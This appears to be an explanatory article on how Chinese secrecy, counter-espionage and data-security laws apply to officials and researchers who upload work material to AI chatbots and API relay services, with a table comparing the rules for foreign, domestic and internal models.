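Employees have to judge for themselves whether unmarked documents are sensitive. ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools* reports that 43 per cent of 6,500 people surveyed in seven countries said they shared sensitive workplace information with AI tools. Of those who used AI, 58 per cent had received no training on its security or privacy risks. The respondents were not officials with access to state secrets, and people may be more careful when they could go to prison. But those who admitted sharing sensitive information evidently recognised it as sensitive, at least when surveyed, so better judgement alone would not have stopped them. The ministry's ban on all "work materials" means employees don't have to judge what is sensitive, but it also rules out many harmless uses.

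Desensitisation works when the sensitive details are incidental to the task. An employee who wants a letter translated can replace the names with initials and put them back afterwards. Xiao Li could not have done this, because the report was about the experimental results. Masking the figures would have left the app little to write from, and deleting only the institution's name would have protected very little. Employees also have to mask the details before the text leaves the office, since an online AI tool asked to do it would receive the original.

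Masking a text does not hide who sent it, either. A provider may still have the user's phone number, and a relay that takes Chinese payment methods may be able to identify the customer from the payment. That may be enough for the kind of inference the ministry warned about in October 2024. Coffman pointed out that several unclassified American documents can need protection at the Secret level or higher once they are combined. An employee masking one document cannot know what colleagues have already sent.

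The ministry's other advice to relay users protects them mainly against outsiders. Changing keys regularly limits what a thief can do with a stolen one, but the relay still reads every request. The ministry tells users to stop, change their keys, scan for viruses and keep the evidence if they notice odd charges, a blocked account or data anomalies, but a relay that quietly copies and sells chats would cause none of these signs.

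Neither the July 2025 post nor the one on relays includes advice for employees who have just pasted a secret into a chatbot themselves. Acting quickly could still help, because the institution might get the provider to delete the chat before anyone copied it. But the employee would first have to admit the mistake, and the only consequence the ministry has described is that Xiao Li was in serious trouble.

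## The secrecy and data rules behind the warnings

A WeChat post by the ministry has no legal force, and nobody can punish an official merely for ignoring one. Penalties come from statutes, the regulations under them and employers' own rules. The ministry's advice can go further than the law. In August 2026 the ministry told officials and researchers to keep all "work materials" out of internet AI tools, but the secrecy law does not stop a clerk from asking a chatbot to shorten a notice about the office car park. However, an institution can adopt the advice as an internal rule and discipline staff who break it.

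### State secrets on unapproved systems

The advice is based mainly on the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). This version took effect on 1 May 2024, and JETRO, Japan's trade promotion body, still listed it as current in March 2026.

The law's Chinese text does not mention AI, but two articles plainly cover chatbots. Article 29 bans sending state secrets over the internet or other public networks without protection that meets state secrecy standards. A commercial app's ordinary encryption would hardly meet them. Article 31 bans storing or processing state secrets on any unclassified system or device. A researcher who used an open model to process state secrets on an ordinary laptop would break Article 31 even if the laptop were offline.

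The implementing regulations, in force since 1 September 2024, cover fragments and rewordings of classified material. Under Article 18, an institution that summarises, combines or elaborates on classified matter must classify the result according to the original. An AI-polished version of a secret briefing is therefore secret too. Article 27 requires approval even for copying an extract. So the ministry was legally as well as technically right to warn officials that a fragment can reveal a secret.

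Provinces add their own rules. Henan's measures, in force since 1 February 2026, specifically forbid officials from putting state secrets into text-recognition apps, messaging tools, social media or online storage against the rules. They do not mention AI writing programs, but the general ban in Article 31 covers them.

### What counts as a leak, and who punishes it

Article 57 of the secrecy law provides disciplinary sanctions for these acts, according to their seriousness, whether or not anyone reads the secret. The secrecy administration's measures on leak cases, which took effect in 2018 under the previous version of the law, treat a secret as leaked if it has passed beyond the authorised group and nobody can prove that outsiders have not learned it. They also treat any unprotected transmission of a secret over the internet as a leak.

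By that definition, Xiao Li leaked secrets as soon as the upload finished. That would explain why the ministry could call this a leak without naming anyone who received the data. The Beijing court in Ms Wu's case took nearly the opposite approach to company information and expected the employer to prove that something had leaked.

The law also covers what to do after pasting a secret into a chatbot, which the ministry's posts left out. Article 47 requires anyone who discovers a leak to act at once and report it. The regulations then give the institution 24 hours to tell the local secrecy department and its own superiors. They offer rewards to people who limit the damage from someone else's leak, but promise no leniency to employees who report themselves.

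Institutions normally discipline their own staff. The secrecy administration and its local departments inspect offices, investigate leaks, and intervene if an institution fails to punish someone. They also decide whether material was a state secret when investigators ask. They must refer suspected crimes to the judicial authorities or to the supervisory bodies that investigate officials. The MSS is responsible for counter-espionage. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, supervises AI providers and data exports.

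The Criminal Law treats supplying state secrets to a foreign organisation or person as a separate offence from disclosing them, with heavier penalties. Disclosure can be a crime even when it is negligent, if the circumstances are serious enough. An employee who pastes a secret into a foreign chatbot to fix the grammar sends it to a foreign company, but this is probably closer to negligent disclosure, because the employee did not mean to supply anyone with secrets.

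Article 4 of the Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, protects state secrets and intelligence, as well as other documents, data, materials and items "related to national security and interests", even if they are not classified. An act counts as espionage under that clause only if a foreign organisation or person carries it out, directs it or funds it, or if someone in China colludes with them, so a careless upload by itself does not qualify. For espionage that falls short of a crime, an individual faces up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, or a higher fine if the illegal gains are large.

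The ministry can investigate even when it doesn't suspect espionage, because Article 70 applies the relevant provisions of the same law to its work against other threats to national security. The ministry's officers may inspect a person's electronic devices with approval from the head of a city-level state security office.

### Work secrets and combined data

Article 64 of the secrecy law requires public bodies to protect work secrets, but leaves the details to separate rules. Under the implementing regulations, central government bodies draw up lists of work secrets for their own fields. Those responsible for leaking a work secret face disciplinary sanctions if the circumstances are serious. Henan's measures add that a state secret may become a work secret after declassification, so a document may still be unsafe to upload after its classification expires.

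Article 36 of the law also covers data that become a state secret when combined. Institutions must manage such data securely, and the authorities must set up controls against leaks of this kind. These duties fall on institutions and regulators, and do not clearly make an engineer liable for typing one harmless message that a stranger could combine with a colleague's. An institution would also struggle to manage the combination if the two messages were together only in an AI company's logs.

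### Important data and core data

The Data Security Law of 2021 covers data that may never have been secret. It creates a category of "important data", which regions and industries list in catalogues, and a more strictly regulated category of "core data". Important data are broadly those that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or tampered with. Core data concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihood and major public interests. The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, likewise grade data by their importance and by the harm that misuse could cause.

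The ministry said that Xiao Li had uploaded "core data", but it may have meant the most important research results rather than the grade of that name in the Data Security Law. It also said that classified information had leaked, which brings the case under the secrecy law whatever the data's grade. The Data Security Law leaves state secrets to the secrecy law.

China's Data Security Law defines "core data", but the phrase "major public interests" in the definition could cover a great deal, and an employee cannot tell from it whether a particular spreadsheet qualifies. Writing about a different ministry case, the China Media Project argued that Chinese law deliberately leaves the term undefined so that the authorities can interpret it as they like, which is not quite right given that definition.

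### Duties of the companies that run AI tools

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to protect what users enter. Providers may not collect unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keep inputs that could identify a user, or unlawfully pass users' inputs to others. These are mainly privacy rules and do not ban all retention of inputs, so a provider could comply and still have a paragraph from a secret briefing in its logs.

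Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. A guide from Guangzhou's city government describes a separate registration for services that connect to a model already on file. A relay reselling Chinese models could presumably register this way, but one selling access to Claude or GPT could do so only if the American companies had filed their models first.

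Sending important data abroad requires a security assessment by the CAC, and large transfers of personal data can require one too. Since March 2024, companies have had to apply for an assessment of important data only if the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that their data are important. In its post on relays, the ministry accused some of them of skipping the legally required assessment. That may be true of some transfers, but a developer asking Claude to find a bug would not usually need an assessment, and the ministry did not specify which data it meant.

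The same post cited the CAC's campaign against AI abuses. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reported that the campaign began on 30 April 2026, would last four months, and targeted disinformation, harm to minors and low-grade AI content known as "digital swill". It would also check whether AI models had completed the required registration. The full list of targets, in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China deploys the special action*, includes counterfeit AI websites and AI agents that steal users' data or account keys, but it does not name relay services.

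In the first stage, the CAC acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of content, according to its July 2026 notice. In the second, it removed another 5.61 million pieces and acted against some 2,400 websites and apps. The examples in its September notice included rewritten classics, fake disaster footage, face-swapped celebrities and chatbots producing pornography, but no leaked secrets. The campaign may have caught some relays for offering unregistered models, but it gave little reason to expect the authorities to deal with relays that sell users' chats.

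### AI inside government

The central government's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025) encourage agencies to use AI for drafting documents, finding information and answering the public's questions. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, issued them. The guidelines are a "basic reference" and set no penalties of their own.

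For common tasks, agencies should use only models that their makers have filed with the CAC. Provinces can run shared models on the government's external network, which is for unclassified work, and counties should normally use those instead of building their own. Sharing models should also mean fewer badly configured servers like the one in Xiao Wang's case, because small offices would have less reason to set up their own.

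The guidelines repeat the old rule that classified information must stay offline. They tell agencies to install "guardrails" that keep state secrets, work secrets and sensitive information out of unclassified models, and to guard against leaks caused by aggregating data. Agencies may use AI in classified systems, but they must introduce it "steadily" and meet the secrecy administration's requirements. The administration's short notice banning classified content from every AI tool therefore seems to omit an exception that official guidance allows.

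The rule on work secrets is harder to apply, because many internal drafts may count as work secrets and the shared provincial models are unclassified. Taken literally, the guidelines encourage officials to draft documents with AI but also require them to keep many drafts out of it. They also do not explain how a guardrail would recognise a work secret. Software can check for classification marks and known project names, but it would probably miss an unmarked draft that named no known project.

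### One research report in three AI tools

Suppose a researcher at a state institute wants help with a report on a new alloy. The alloy's composition might be a state secret. Or the report might contain an internal assessment the institute treats as a work secret, measurements a regulator has listed as important data, or a trade secret that matters only to competitors. The table shows the main rule for each case. "Internal model" means one the institute has approved for ordinary work.

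| Content | Foreign chatbot | Domestic chatbot | Internal model | Main enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State secret | Banned by Articles 29 and 31 of the secrecy law; possibly also the crime of supplying secrets abroad | Banned by the same articles | Banned by Article 31 unless the system is approved for secrets at that level | The institute and the secrecy administration; the MSS or other investigators if they suspect a crime |
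| Work secret | Breaks the rules on work secrets | Breaks the same rules | Government guidelines exclude it from unclassified models | The institute and its superiors |
| Important data | Needs a CAC security assessment before export | No export, but data protection duties apply | The same protection duties apply | The CAC and industry regulators |
| Trade secret | Depends on contracts and the institute's rules | Depends on the same rules | Normally allowed | The institute and the courts |

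When the categories overlap, the strictest rule applies. A classified system must pass testing by a body that the secrecy administration has set up or authorised, and then a review by a secrecy department at city level or above, so approval from the institute's own IT staff is not enough for a state secret. The guidelines on AI models are addressed to government departments, so an institute outside government would have to consult its own rules on work secrets.

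Uploading a state secret to a chatbot is illegal whether the chatbot is Chinese or foreign, but the authorities can do more about a leak to a Chinese one. Article 34 requires network operators in China to help investigators and, when ordered, delete leaked secrets. In serious cases, an operator that fails to deal with a leak or to cooperate faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan. The authorities have no comparable power over a foreign company that does no business in China.

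### Broad definitions

The researcher may not know which row of the table applies. The law requires a mark on classified documents, which settles many cases, but something the researcher has just written has no mark. The American law firm WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept the original definition of state secrets. Article 13 covers secrets in economic and social development, science and technology, defence and diplomacy, among other fields, and anything else the secrecy administration designates.

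More precise lists give the name and level of each secret matter. But Article 15 requires the authorities to publish their rules on these only "within the relevant scope", so a contractor or an outside researcher may never see them. If the lists do not settle a case, the institution must protect the material provisionally and refer the question upwards within ten working days. The secrecy authorities then have another ten working days to decide. An employee is unlikely to go through this process before asking a chatbot to improve a paragraph. If the paragraph later becomes part of a leak investigation, the same authorities can rule on whether it was secret, and the employee may only find out then.

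Some of the worry about work secrets seems overstated. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the concept mainly binds government staff and was not aimed at foreign companies. Article 64 supports this by placing the duty to protect work secrets on public bodies and institutions that handle state secrets. Many of the people the ministry is addressing work for these institutions, so the concern still applies to them.

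Officials defend the breadth of the rules by citing changes in technology. China Daily's *State secrets law revised to handle online leaks* (2024) reported that the secrecy administration had strengthened the law's provisions on online information because, it said, digital technology had made state secrets harder to manage. When the implementing regulations followed, China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024) reported officials as saying that the risks had become more varied and better hidden. General wording has an advantage here, because Article 31 covered AI chatbots without having to name them.

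Officials also say they are making classification more precise. Mengcheng County Government's *新修订《中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法》自2024年5月1日起施行* (2024) reproduces an official explanation that the scope of secrets must be "necessary and reasonable" and that institutions must now review their secrets every year. Under classification rules in force since May 2025, institutions are to classify as little as possible. Officials can face sanctions if they classify something wrongly and this has serious consequences.

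These safeguards should reduce the number of documents marked secret without good reason. They offer much less protection to someone holding an unmarked document. They also do not limit the Counter-Espionage Law's category of other material related to national security, which applies without any classification decision.
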